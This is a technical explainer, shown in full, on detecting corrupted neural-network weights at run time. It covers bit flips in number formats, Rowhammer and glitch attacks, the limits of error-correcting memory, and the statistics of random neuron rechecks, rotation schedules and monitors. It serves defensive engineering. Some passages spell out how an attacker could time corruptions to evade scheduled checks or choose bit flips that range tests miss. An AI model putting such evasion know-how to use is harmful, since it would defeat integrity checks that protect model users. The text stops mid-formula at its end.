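# Detecting corrupted neural network weights at run time: random neuron checks, signatures and their cost

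## How weights get corrupted and what a runtime check must notice

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many stored numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Once trained, the network performs inference. It takes an input such as a photograph or a prompt, combines it with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and returns an answer. The weights of a large language model fill gigabytes of memory and stay there for as long as the model serves requests.

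Bits in memory sometimes change because of an attack or a hardware fault. A changed bit in a weight usually triggers no error message, because the altered bits still decode to some number and the network keeps computing with it. The network's answers may stay the same, get slightly worse or become useless, but they usually still look ordinary. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for wrong results that raise no error. Runtime checks are extra computations, done while the network is in use, that compare some property of the network with its correct value and raise an alarm when the two differ. Which check works depends heavily on how the corruption happened and which bits it changed.

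### Layers, neurons and weights

A network consists of layers, and the core of most layers is a single matrix multiplication, y = Wx. Here x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights, and y is the list of numbers going out. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, meaning one output of the layer. Neuron i multiplies every input by the matching weight in its row and adds up the products:

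yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

A neuron usually applies a simple nonlinear function to its weighted sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with weights 0.25, −0.10 and 0.40 and inputs 2, 1 and 0.5 computes the sum 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60.

If a fault changes the weight Wᵢⱼ by Δ, the sum of neuron i changes by Δ·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. The other neurons in the layer are unaffected, so a check that covers only them will miss the fault at this layer, though the error can spread to many neurons in later layers. If xⱼ is zero, neuron i also computes the correct sum. The corrupted weight then stays in memory but has no effect until an input makes xⱼ nonzero.

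A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its blocks of weights (the "experts") for each piece of text, so many faults can land in weights it doesn't use. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the weights of two Microsoft language models from the same family, one ordinary and one mixture-of-experts. On a set of science questions, the ordinary model lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and the mixture-of-experts model lost 0.7. They attribute the smaller loss to many faults landing in weights that the model never used, since only 20–30% of the experts were active on these questions.

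### What one flipped bit does to a weight

How much a corrupted bit changes a weight depends on the number format and the bit's position. Deployed models commonly use 8-bit integers (INT8) or bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format.

Weights are usually fractions, so storing them in INT8 requires converting them to integers. In the symmetric scheme described in *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025), a group of weights shares one scale s, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 127. Each weight is approximately s times a stored integer. If the largest absolute weight in a group is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of 0.25 is stored as 50, or 00110010 in binary. The hardware reads these bits in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. This gives a range from −128 to 127, as *INT v.s. FP* (2025) notes. If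 the lowest bit flips, 50 becomes 51 and the weight becomes 0.255. If the top bit flips instead, 50 becomes −78 and the weight becomes −0.39.

A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits e and seven fraction bits f, and its ordinary values follow the rule

value = ± 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

The weight 0.25 is 2⁻², so e is 125 (01111101 in binary) and f is 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit barely changes the weight, but flipping the top exponent bit raises e to 253, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁶, a number with 38 digits.

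| Format | Bit that flips | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, scale 0.005 | lowest | 0.25 | 0.255 |
| INT8, scale 0.005 | second-highest | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| INT8, scale 0.005 | highest | 0.25 | −0.39 |
| bfloat16 | lowest fraction bit | 0.25 | 0.25195 |
| bfloat16 | lowest exponent bit | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| bfloat16 | second-highest exponent bit | 0.25 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| bfloat16 | highest exponent bit | 0.25 | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |
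| bfloat16 | sign bit | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the neuron above, where this weight is multiplied by an input of 2, the worst INT8 bit flip changes the sum from 0.60 to −0.68, while the worst bfloat16 flip changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, half the largest number the format can hold.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) explains that a flip in an integer adds or subtracts a bounded amount, at most 128 times the scale for INT8, while a flip in a floating-point exponent multiplies the weight, possibly by many orders of magnitude. However, the scale of an integer weight is often a floating-point number. A flip there rescales every weight in the group at once, and a check that covers only the integers would miss it.

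Experiments support the ranking. Huang and colleagues found that language models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float16 has only five exponent bits, which limits the damage. In their tests, flipping the top exponent bit in the float16 activations of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini cut accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%. Flips at every other position left accuracy above 80%.

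A detector can easily find the giant values by testing for absurdly large numbers. Flips in the lowest bits are hard to detect but mostly harmless. Flips between these extremes are the most difficult because they can do harm while leaving a weight within its normal range. For example, a weight corrupted to −0.39 looks normal in a layer whose weights run from −0.635 to 0.635.

### Where the corruption comes from

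Memory chips hold bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Rapid, repeated access to one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows until bits there flip, an effect known as Rowhammer. An electromagnetic pulse from a coil near the chip can garble data on its way to or from memory. A voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply, can make circuits produce wrong values. A clock glitch disrupts the timing signal, so a circuit may pass on a result before it is ready. Manufacturing flaws or wear can also make chips compute wrong results without an attacker, and high-energy particles occasionally flip bits even in healthy chips.

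Errors from defective chips often differ from the single flipped bit described in textbooks. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate, with one gate at a time stuck at 0 or 1, for more than three million simulator hours. About half of the corrupted output values were zero, typically because a fault in the control logic had switched a computation off. Another 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, the values that software most often tests for. Among the corruptions that consisted of flipped bits, fewer than 40% involved a single bit. Good results on single-bit flips therefore show how a detector handles only a minority of the errors that a defective GPU produces.

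It is hard to say how often any of this happens in practice. Tung and colleagues cite a report that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions while Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs. That figure leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

### Faults that stay and faults that pass

A persistent fault, typically a flipped bit in a stored weight, affects every inference that uses the weight until someone reloads or repairs it. A transient fault affects one computation and leaves the stored weights intact. Huang and colleagues compared the two by injecting single faults while three language models were reading programming problems. On average, the models solved 42.4% of the problems without faults, 40.2% with a transient fault and 38.2% with a fault in a weight. The larger drop from weight faults makes sense for long answers, because a corrupted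 weight acts on each new word, while a transient error that leaves the current word unchanged may do no further harm.

A defective chip doesn't fit this division well. The weights in memory are correct and each wrong result is a transient fault, but the errors keep recurring, and reloading the model doesn't help. A signature, which is a checksum or hash of the stored weights, will still match, so only a check on the computation itself could detect the errors.

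The distinction also explains why verifying the model file is not enough. Operators can compare a hash of the file with a published value before loading it, which guards against a tampered download or a failing disk. But loading creates a second copy in the accelerator's memory, and inference reads that copy. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed on edge devices (computers that run a model on site, for example inside a robot) that physical faults during loading can persist in the weights until the next reload, while the file on disk stays untouched. The paper also notes that Ollama and vLLM, two programs for serving language models, do not check the weights once they are in memory. Some serving software also converts weights to a smaller format while loading them, so the bytes in memory differ from those in the file even without a fault, and the file's hash cannot be used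 to check them.

### Chance and choice

Random bit flips usually do little damage. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per trial, and the largest average drop across their three models was about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on tasks where the model writes out an answer. Such averages can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small INT8 language model, each flipping a random 0.03% of the weight bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of the 500 (5.2%), its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, passed 100, the study's threshold for catastrophic failure. The highest perplexity was 6,442. Further tests identified single bits that could reproduce such a collapse when flipped alone.

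Attackers can corrupt weights deliberately. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) showed that flipping one well-chosen bit can ruin a large language model, in bfloat16 and in most INT8 cases, while the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer. A test for out-of-range weights would miss it.

An average detection rate is informative when faults are random, and a check that catches the rare catastrophic faults may be good enough even if it misses most of the others. The average is much less informative when there is an attacker, because someone who knows how the check works can choose changes that it misses.

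### Error-correcting memory

Many processors already protect data in hardware, below the level of the network, with error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores a few check bits alongside each block of data. On every read, the hardware recomputes the check bits from the data and compares them with the stored ones. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies its position and the hardware flips it back. Two flips produce a pattern that fits no single position, so the hardware detects the error but cannot repair it. Three or more flips may produce the same pattern as a single flip somewhere else. The hardware then flips a correct bit, records a successful repair and passes on data with more errors than before.

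Switching on ECC had prevented the earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory, according to an August 2026 security advisory from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers. OSG issued the advisory because NVIDIA had updated its guidance on a stronger attack. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA workstation cards that appear to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. In four memory banks of one card (an RTX A6000) with ECC switched on, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. In the silent corruption, three bits flipped, and the hardware treated this as a correctable error and introduced a fourth wrong bit.

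In runs with ECC switched off on four card models with four banks each, Lin and colleagues found 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three had. These figures estimate what ECC would have faced rather than failures of ECC, so they do not belong in the same total as the 95 events above.

On the A6000, ECC flagged 94 of 95 errors that it could not fix. That is a good record, but one miss is too few to estimate the true rate reliably, and an attacker needs only one undetected error. Even after the hardware detected an uncorrectable error, programs on the GPU could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them.

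The attack produced no flips on the other GPUs that Lin and colleagues tried, including newer cards with the same memory type as the vulnerable ones and cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is common in data centres. The counts therefore describe one generation of workstation hardware. ECC also has gaps unrelated to this attack. Edge accelerators often lack it, as Horvath and colleagues note, and an electromagnetic pulse tends to flip several neighbouring bits at once. ECC protects stored data but not arithmetic. Tung and colleagues recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption on a simulated GPU with error-correcting memory and caches. A runtime check on the network is worthwhile mainly where ECC is absent, where several bits flip together, or where the fault is in the computation.

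### How to measure a check

Four numbers describe a detector. The detection rate is the share of faults that the detector flags. This rate means little unless the tester says whether it covers all faults or only harmful ones. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks or inferences that the detector flags. Detection delay is the time, or the number of inferences, between the fault and the alarm. Inference overhead is the time that the check adds to an inference, as a share of the inference time without the check.

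Suppose testers inject 200 faults into a model, one at a time, and 50 of them change its answers. A check flags 90 of the 200, including 48 of the 50 harmful ones. Its detection rate is 45% for all faults and 96% for harmful faults, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. The check also raises 20 alarms on 10,000 fault-free inferences, a false alarm rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a service that handles a million inferences a day would see 2,000 false alarms, very likely far more than its real faults.

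If one inference takes 40 milliseconds and a 200-millisecond check runs after every hundredth inference, the check adds an average of 2 milliseconds per inference, an overhead of 5%. A persistent fault that the check always catches is detected about 50 inferences after it occurs on average and 100 at worst, and the answers in between may be wrong. Running the check half as often cuts the overhead to 2.5% and doubles the delay. Transient faults are much harder to catch for the same overhead. The error leaves no trace in memory once the inference is over, and a check that recomputes part of every hundredth inference has at most a 1% chance of examining the affected one.

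Huang and colleagues tested a method in which the model generates the first token (roughly, the first word) of its answer twice. If the two tokens differ, the system discards the run and tries again. This caught 82.2% of the harmful computation faults they injected and added 3.37% to the time before the first token appears. For a long answer, the check adds a smaller percentage to the total time.

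The same method would be nearly useless against a persistent fault, because both runs read the same corrupted weight and would normally produce the same wrong word. Every check needs a reference value unaffected by the fault: a stored hash, a recorded response, or a result recomputed from clean weights. When that value was made matters as much as where it is kept. If a fault strikes during loading and software then computes the hash from memory, the hash will match the corrupted weights, and later checks against it will miss the fault. Horvath and colleagues recommend comparing the weights in memory with trusted hashes kept in secure storage.

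The checker must also be intact. A flipped bit in a stored reference value only causes a false alarm, but one in the comparison code could suppress every later alarm. Running the comparison on a different processor from the network helps a good deal against failing hardware, since a single defect is unlikely to affect both. An attacker is harder to keep out. Lin and colleagues used memory errors on a GPU to take full control of the host computer, even with ECC switched on, and an attacker with that access controls any checker running on the host as well as the weights.

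## Rechecking a random sample of neurons

The most direct way to check a neuron's output is to compute it again from trusted weights. Rechecking every neuron means running the whole network twice. Random neuron monitoring takes far less computation because it rechecks only a few neurons on each inference, choosing a different few each time. Any one check will probably miss a fault in a single neuron, but a corrupted weight stays in memory until someone repairs it, so later checks may still find it.

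### The procedure

For a layer with n neurons, the checker takes four steps on each inference:

1. It saves the inputs x that reached the layer and the values that the layer computed from them.
2. It draws m of the n neurons at random, without drawing any neuron twice.
3. It recomputes the weighted sum of each drawn neuron from x and a trusted copy of that neuron's weights.
4. It compares each result with the saved value and raises an alarm if any pair differs.

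The neurons to recheck should be drawn after the layer has finished, because an attacker who could see the selection earlier would leave those neurons alone and corrupt others.

With integer weights and inputs, the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so any difference is an error. Floating-point rounding does depend on the order, so two correctly working processors can produce sums that differ in the last digits. The check then needs a tolerance, and it will miss errors smaller than that.

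In the earlier example, the neuron's correct sum is 0.60. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight changes the sum to −0.68, an error that a check with any sensible tolerance would catch. Flipping the lowest bit changes the sum only to 0.61. A check with a tolerance of 0.05 would miss that error, but an error that small would rarely matter.

### Where the trusted weights come from

The recheck needs trusted weights stored separately from the memory that the network uses. If it read the same memory, it would repeat any error caused by a corrupted weight. It could then detect only glitches in the arithmetic, which are unlikely to recur in exactly the same form.

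One remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in protected memory. The copy has to cover the whole layer because any neuron can be drawn. It can be stored in slower and cheaper memory than the original, because the checker reads only a fraction m/n of it per inference. Checking the same m neurons every time would reduce the copy to m rows, but the checks would never detect a fault in any other neuron.

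A second processor with its own memory also protects against faulty arithmetic. In *Emulated Integrity Replica*, Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026) run a network on an accelerator and use the ordinary processor on the same chip to recompute parts of it. They assume that error-correcting memory keeps the processor's copy intact.

If the network regularly runs a fixed test input, the checker can store each neuron's correct output for that input instead of a copy of the weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons then needs 4,096 stored numbers instead of 16.8 million. The stored outputs apply only to the test input, so the check cannot catch a transient fault that occurs while the network is processing real inputs.

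*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Merkle tree, which lets the checker store only a single hash. Each hash in the tree covers the two below it, so the top hash depends on every weight. An untrusted machine can send one neuron's weights together with the few hashes that link them to the top. The checker uses these to recompute the top hash and compares the result with its stored copy. In a tree with one leaf per neuron, a layer of 4,096 neurons needs 12 such hashes for each neuron checked.

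A checker that holds trusted weights could instead compare them bit by bit with the weights in the accelerator's memory, without doing any arithmetic. This would detect a changed weight even when its input is zero, and rounding would not matter. Recomputing the neuron is therefore worthwhile mainly when the arithmetic is also in doubt, as on a defective chip. If only the stored weights are at risk, a checksum may be enough and use fewer resources.

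### The odds of catching a fault

Suppose that k of the n neurons currently produce wrong sums. The checker misses the fault if all m of its draws land on the other n − k neurons. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(n, m) possible draws, and C(n − k, m) of them avoid every corrupted neuron. All draws are equally likely, so

P(miss) = C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

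With 10 neurons, 2 of them corrupted, and 3 draws, the formula gives 56/120, so the check misses the fault 47% of the time. With one corrupted neuron, the formula reduces to 1 − m/n.

A persistent fault faces a fresh, independent draw on every inference. To survive t inferences it must escape t times in a row, so for one corrupted neuron

P(detected within t inferences) = 1 − (1 − m/n)^t

and the average wait is n/m inferences. The table applies the formulas to a layer of 4,096 neurons with 41 rechecks per inference, about 1% of the layer.

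| Corrupted neurons | Chance of detection on one inference | Average wait (inferences) | Wait for 95% certainty (inferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 100 | 298 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.6 | 3 |

Detection times vary widely around the average. For a single corrupted neuron, half of all faults are detected within 69 inferences, but 37% are still undetected after 100 and 1% after 458. A camera system that handles 30 images per second would take about 3 seconds on average to detect the fault, and about 10 seconds to detect it with 95% certainty. A language model runs through its layers once for each new token, so the 298 inferences needed for 95% certainty correspond to a few paragraphs of text, and a user might have read the whole answer before the alarm.

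The checker has only one random sample in which to catch a transient fault. If the fault affects a single neuron, a 1% sample catches it 1% of the time, and a 95% detection rate requires rechecking 95% of the neurons.

These figures are calculations, not measurements. No published detector of weight faults that draws neurons uniformly at random appears to come with a measured detection rate and delay. The formulas also rest on assumptions that a real system may not meet:

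- **Every corrupted neuron shows its error.** If the input to the corrupted weight is zero on half of all inferences, the average wait doubles to 200 inferences and the wait for 95% certainty rises to about 600. In a mixture-of-experts model, a fault in a rarely used expert could take much longer to surface.
- **The checker covers every layer.** A network with 100 such layers needs 41 rechecks in each of them. With only 41 for the whole network, the average wait for a single corrupted neuron grows to about 10,000 inferences.
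- **Each weight serves one neuron.** In a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filter of weights across an image, one weight contributes to many outputs.

Random rechecks are much more likely to catch a corrupted weight if many neurons share it. One example is the image classifier AlexNet, which Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021) use in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* to test a different method, monitoring the fraction of active neurons in each layer without recomputing any. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions and so has 290,400 outputs. A corrupted filter weight can change all 3,025 outputs of its filter, or 1/96 of the layer's outputs. If it does, 41 random rechecks would catch it about 35% of the time, although they cover only 0.014% of the layer. Rechecking one output from each filter,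 96 in total, would cover all the layer's filter weights, provided that the weights have nonzero inputs at the chosen positions.

When a language model reads a prompt, each neuron also processes every token with the same weights. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, rechecking all the neurons on a single token adds only 0.1% to the layer's arithmetic. But the checker still has to read the entire trusted copy of the weights, which may take longer than the arithmetic. The check would also miss a transient error on any of the other 999 tokens.

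### Taking the neurons in turn

Random sampling wastes effort by rechecking some neurons before others have been checked once. A fixed rotation avoids this by splitting the 4,096 neurons into 100 groups of at most 41 and checking one group per inference. It detects a persistent fault that shows on every input after about 50 inferences on average and 100 at most.

*HyCA* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes an accelerator that checks its hardware in rotation in this way. The main array has 32 × 32 processing elements, each with a multiplier and an adder. A separate, hardened unit repeats a small part of each element's work in turn and compares the results. One full scan takes 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,056 clock cycles, fewer than the accelerator needs for a normal layer. But the hardened unit receives the same weights as the array, so it can detect a worn-out multiplier but not a corrupted weight.

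Checking only part of the time is an older idea. *Sampling + DMR* (2011) proposed running a processor in duplicate for a small share of each period, such as 1%, to find permanent defects. Constant checking is unnecessary because these defects do not go away.

An attacker who knows the rotation schedule and can change weights at will could corrupt a neuron just after its check and restore it just before the next one, controlling up to 99 inferences without being detected. Random draws leave no such safe period, and they catch a corruption that lasts 50 inferences 40% of the time.

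A compromise is to keep the rotation but shuffle the order of the neurons at the start of each round. Every neuron is still checked once per round. The longest wait between checks is almost two rounds, for a neuron that comes first in one round and last in the next.

| Order of checks | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of catching a corruption that an attacker removes after 50 inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
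| Fresh random draw | 100 | no limit | 40% |
| Fixed rotation | 50 | 100 | 0% if the attacker knows the schedule |
| Rotation, reshuffled each round | 59 | 199 | at least 44% |

These figures are again calculated for one corrupted neuron among 4,096, with 41 rechecks per inference. The reshuffled rotation beats the fresh draw in every column. The fresh draw's one advantage is that an attacker can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. With a reshuffled rotation, an attacker who can watch the checks knows that a neuron checked early in a round won't be checked again until the next round.

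A fixed rotation is the better choice against random faults, because they don't depend on the checking schedule. It is probably also good enough against Rowhammer, where a flip takes time to prepare and the attacker can't easily undo it at a chosen moment. Random sampling is worth the longer detection time when an attacker can write to memory freely or time a glitch precisely. Even then, a single well-timed glitch in one neuron has a 99% chance of escaping detection. Random sampling helps when the attacker has to repeat the glitch, because each attempt risks detection.

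### When errors spread to later layers

A wrong value from one neuron becomes an input to the next layer and may change the outputs of hundreds of neurons there. Whether k therefore grows from layer to layer, making the fault easier to find, depends on which inputs the checker uses.

The recheck uses the inputs that actually reached the layer. If a neuron in the next layer has correct weights but receives a wrong input, the recheck repeats the same sum and finds no mismatch. Only the neuron with the corrupted weight can trigger the alarm, so the chance of detection stays at 1% per inference however far the error has spread.

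A checker could instead compute each layer's correct inputs itself, starting from the original image or prompt. It could then also detect disturbed neurons in later layers. If 100 neurons in one of those layers changed noticeably, 41 draws from that layer would catch the fault 64% of the time. But the checker would have to compute all the earlier layers in full, which defeats the purpose of sampling.

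Anchuri and colleagues want a customer to be able to verify that a cloud provider ran the promised model and not a cheaper one. They first considered testing one random neuron against the promised model's weights. They dropped the idea because differences between two models typically appeared only in late layers, so a neuron from an early layer would usually pass.

In their final method, the provider first commits to all the activations, again with a Merkle tree, so that it cannot change them later. The customer then checks a path of neurons, starting with a random output neuron, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, they could tell the two models apart with every path they tried.

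These results are of little use for judging how well the method detects bit flips, because a substituted model differs from the original in a great many neurons, while a flipped bit in a weight may affect just one. Anchuri and colleagues find that a single path detects one altered neuron with a probability of at most 1/N, where N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. With 4,096 neurons this limit is 0.024%, the same as the sampling formula gives for m = 1. Raising it to about 1% takes 41 independent paths.

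*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a language model's inference into chunks, which are larger than single neurons, and produces cryptographic proofs for a sample of them. The proofs cover a replay of the inference under fixed rounding rules. They don't show that an earlier run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic took place, so they may not reveal a transient fault in that run.

The position of a fault also affects how much harm it does, and researchers disagree about which layers to check most. *EPSILON* (2025), a detector that adjusts its alarm thresholds for each layer, is based on the observation that faults in earlier layers tend to spread and grow. Malik and colleagues found the opposite in a small image classifier, where the early convolutional layers generally masked faults and the last layers passed them on.

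One reason for the masking, according to Ordoñez and Yang (2024) in *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, is that activation functions and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small area) discard many errors from convolutional layers. An error in the last layer has no later step to discard it.

Both observations can be true, because an early error reaches more neurons but also passes through more steps that might erase it. The size of the error probably matters a lot, since max pooling removes a value that is slightly too low but passes on one that is far too high. Engineers who want to recheck some layers more than others should therefore first inject faults into their own network and see which ones change its answers.

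### Choosing neurons by importance

If most harmful faults strike a small group of neurons, a checker can focus on that group. Malik and colleagues tried this with LeNet-5, a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, where every neuron receives all the layer's inputs. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In simulation, they flipped bits in the results of single multiplications and checked whether the predicted class changed.

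For the fully connected layers, they ranked the products of input and weight by size. In the first of the three layers, the largest 30% of the products accounted for all the misclassifications they observed. In the other two, the largest 17% and 18% were enough. They chose 30% as the default and report a detection rate of at least 95%. This is best read as a rate for harmful faults, since the experiments counted misclassifications.

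Their checker, called Rabbit, is a C program on the chip's ordinary processor. It recomputes the selected operations and compares them with the accelerator's results. If the results differ, a slower program called Tortoise simulates the accelerator gate by gate from the last good state and restores the correct values. This scheme needs no extra circuits, whereas duplicating the accelerator would roughly double its area and power.

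The processor is much slower than the accelerator, though. The accelerator finishes a fully connected layer of 4,096 multiplications in 43.54 microseconds, while the processor needs about 0.14 microseconds for each multiplication. While the layer runs, the processor can therefore recheck

43.54 / 0.14 ≈ 311 multiplications

or 7.6% of the layer. Malik and colleagues nevertheless call checking 30% feasible within the processor's time budget. Thirty percent is 1,228 multiplications, which take about 172 microseconds, almost four times as long as the layer itself. Even if the processor starts at the same moment as the accelerator, it finishes some 128 microseconds late.

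So the 30% check is feasible only if the accelerator waits for the processor or the alarm can come later. Waiting would make this layer take about four times as long. Allowing a late alarm adds less delay, because the processor could catch up while the accelerator works on other layers, but the network may have acted on a wrong answer by then. The processor must also have nothing more urgent to do.

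Other steps take far longer. Capturing the accelerator's state took 31 milliseconds and validating it took 39 milliseconds, roughly 700 and 900 times as long as the layer took. Malik and colleagues say that only rare faults trigger the capture, but their procedure also calls for it at regular checkpoints. A system that captured the state after every layer would spend nearly all its time on the check.

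The 30% figure is also ambiguous, because it refers sometimes to neurons and sometimes to multiplications. Rechecking 30% of the multiplications verifies 30% of the neurons only if the selected products make up complete neurons, since a neuron's output can be compared only after all its products have been added up. The largest products may instead be scattered over nearly all the neurons in a layer.

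Random sampling would fit the 7.6% budget without delay if the checker could compare single products. It would catch a transient fault in one product only 7.6% of the time, far less often than the importance ranking catches harmful faults. It would detect a persistent fault after 13 inferences on average, and within 38 inferences with 95% probability. Random sampling also leaves no operation permanently unchecked. A ranking based on an uncorrupted network can omit a weight that was close to zero until a bit flip made it large, and an attacker who knows the ranking can target the operations it leaves out. Malik and colleagues warn against applying the 30% figure to other networks.

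### Letting suspicious outputs trigger the recheck

Ordoñez and Yang select neurons by the values the neurons have just produced. Their defence protects the last layer of an image classifier, which computes one score per class. The attacker times a clock glitch to push the answer towards chosen classes. This attack relies on the accelerator computing the scores in a fixed order, several at a time. With 1,000 classes in groups of 16, there are 63 groups.

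The first part of the defence changes the order on every run. If there are g groups, the group in position i is

(a + i × s) mod g

where a is a random starting point and s is a step size that shares no factor with g, so that every group gets exactly one turn. With eight groups, a = 6 and s = 5, the order is 6, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1. A glitch at a given moment now hits an unpredictable group. In tests on three networks, the attack had succeeded in pushing 67–90% of images into the target classes. The permuted order alone reduced this to between 1.1% and 1.3%, though the glitches could still cause other wrong answers.

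The second part checks for those errors. The scores are 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, and a wrong score is most dangerous when it is high, because the network chooses the class with the highest score. The accelerator therefore recomputes a group if any of its scores reaches a threshold, which was 96, 112 or 120 depending on the network. If the two runs give different scores, it keeps the one closer to zero.

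The second computation comes after a random delay. If it ran immediately after the first, a slightly longer glitch could corrupt both, and if it always ran at the end of the layer, the attacker could aim a second glitch there. In the example with eight groups, if group 3 looks suspicious, its second run might come four positions later.

Ordoñez and Yang detected 90–93% of faults that changed the prediction, but only 41–77% of all faulty groups. They computed 1.45–1.61% of the last layer's groups twice, or about one group in 63. This is expected because the correct class normally has a high score and triggers a recheck of its own group. The repeated work is an even smaller share of the whole inference. Rechecking one group at random would take the same amount of computation but catch a glitch in a single group only 1.6% of the time.

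The scheme misses a glitch that merely lowers the correct class's score and lets another class win. More importantly, it cannot detect a flipped bit in a stored weight, because both runs use the same weights.

### Using a small network to check a large one

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) checks the network's final answer instead of recomputing individual neurons. It trains a much smaller network to imitate the main one and runs both on every input. If both predict the same class, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, the main network runs again, and the system accepts its second answer whether or not it matches the small network's.

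The small network is less accurate, so its output sometimes differs from that of the network it checks even when there is no fault. A larger one would cause fewer of these false alarms but take more computation. Li and colleagues search for the size that minimizes total computation. They can also merge classes that the small network often confuses, such as cats and dogs, if mixing them up would do little harm. This reduces reruns, but a fault that changes the output from "cat" to "dog" then goes unnoticed.

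They tested the method on four image-recognition tasks by flipping random bits in networks with 8-bit weights. The detection rates below include only faults that changed the predicted class and count all such errors equally. The overhead is the number of extra multiplications and additions, not measured time.

| Task | Classes | Harmful faults detected | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 75.9% | 9.1% |
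| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 94.9% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 80.8% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 83.0% | 36.8% |

On traffic signs the two networks agreed on 98.75% of the inputs, so reruns were rare. On CIFAR-100 they agreed on only 75.8%, so the main network had to run again on almost a quarter of the inputs even without a fault. The method therefore suits tasks that a small network can do nearly as well as a large one.

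Li and colleagues assume that the same fault will not affect two runs in a row. They argue that a Rowhammer attack takes minutes to prepare, so an attacker has no time to repeat it before the rerun. The assumption holds for a glitch in the computation, but a flipped bit in a stored weight remains in the second run. If the corrupted main network classifies a stop sign as a yield sign, the small network's output differs and the main network runs again. It makes the same mistake, and the system accepts the result.

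The check thus detects persistent faults, but rerunning the inference does not correct them. The system would first have to reload the weights from a trusted copy. If it did so after every disagreement, it would reload about once in 80 inferences on the traffic signs and once in four on CIFAR-100, even when the memory has no faults.

Counting the disagreements would add less overhead. On the traffic signs, 300 fault-free inferences should produce about four disagreements. A corrupted weight that raised the disagreement rate to 10% would produce about 30, enough to justify reloading the weights. But a fault that changes the answer only for a few unusual inputs would barely affect the count.

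## Comparing neuron activity with learned normal ranges

Rechecking a neuron requires a trusted copy of its weights. Comparing the network's activity with learned normal ranges takes fewer resources. Engineers run the network with correct weights on many clean inputs and work out a normal range for each quantity they want to watch, such as the largest activation in a layer. In use, a monitor measures these quantities on every inference and flags the inference if any of them is out of range.

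The monitor needs only a few reference values per layer. It also works on real inputs, so it may catch transient faults as well as persistent ones. But it can miss a wrong value that lies within the normal range, and it can raise a false alarm when an unusual input pushes an uncorrupted network outside that range.

### Setting the false alarm rate

A wider normal range causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Each extra quantity, or feature, that a monitor checks adds false alarms, so a monitor that checks several needs a wider range for each to keep the total from rising.

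*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), a hardware monitor for small devices, sets the normal range of each feature from a limit α on the share of clean inferences it may flag. If it watches d features, each gets an equal part of this limit, α/d, split equally between values that are too low and values that are too high. A feature's normal range therefore excludes the lowest α/(2d) and the highest α/(2d) of its values on clean inputs.

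With α = 1% and d = 8, each feature is allowed a 0.125% chance of falling out of range, or 0.0625% at each end. The chance that at least one feature is out of range is at most 8 × 0.125% = 1%, even if the features are related. Among 5,000 clean inferences, only about three fall beyond each end of a feature's range, so a few unusual images determine its limits.

A corrupted weight affects many inferences, so the monitor can wait for a second flag before it raises an alarm. TERMon's prototype requires two flags in three successive inferences. If the monitor flags each inference independently with probability p, a given set of three triggers the alarm with probability

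3p²(1 − p) + p³

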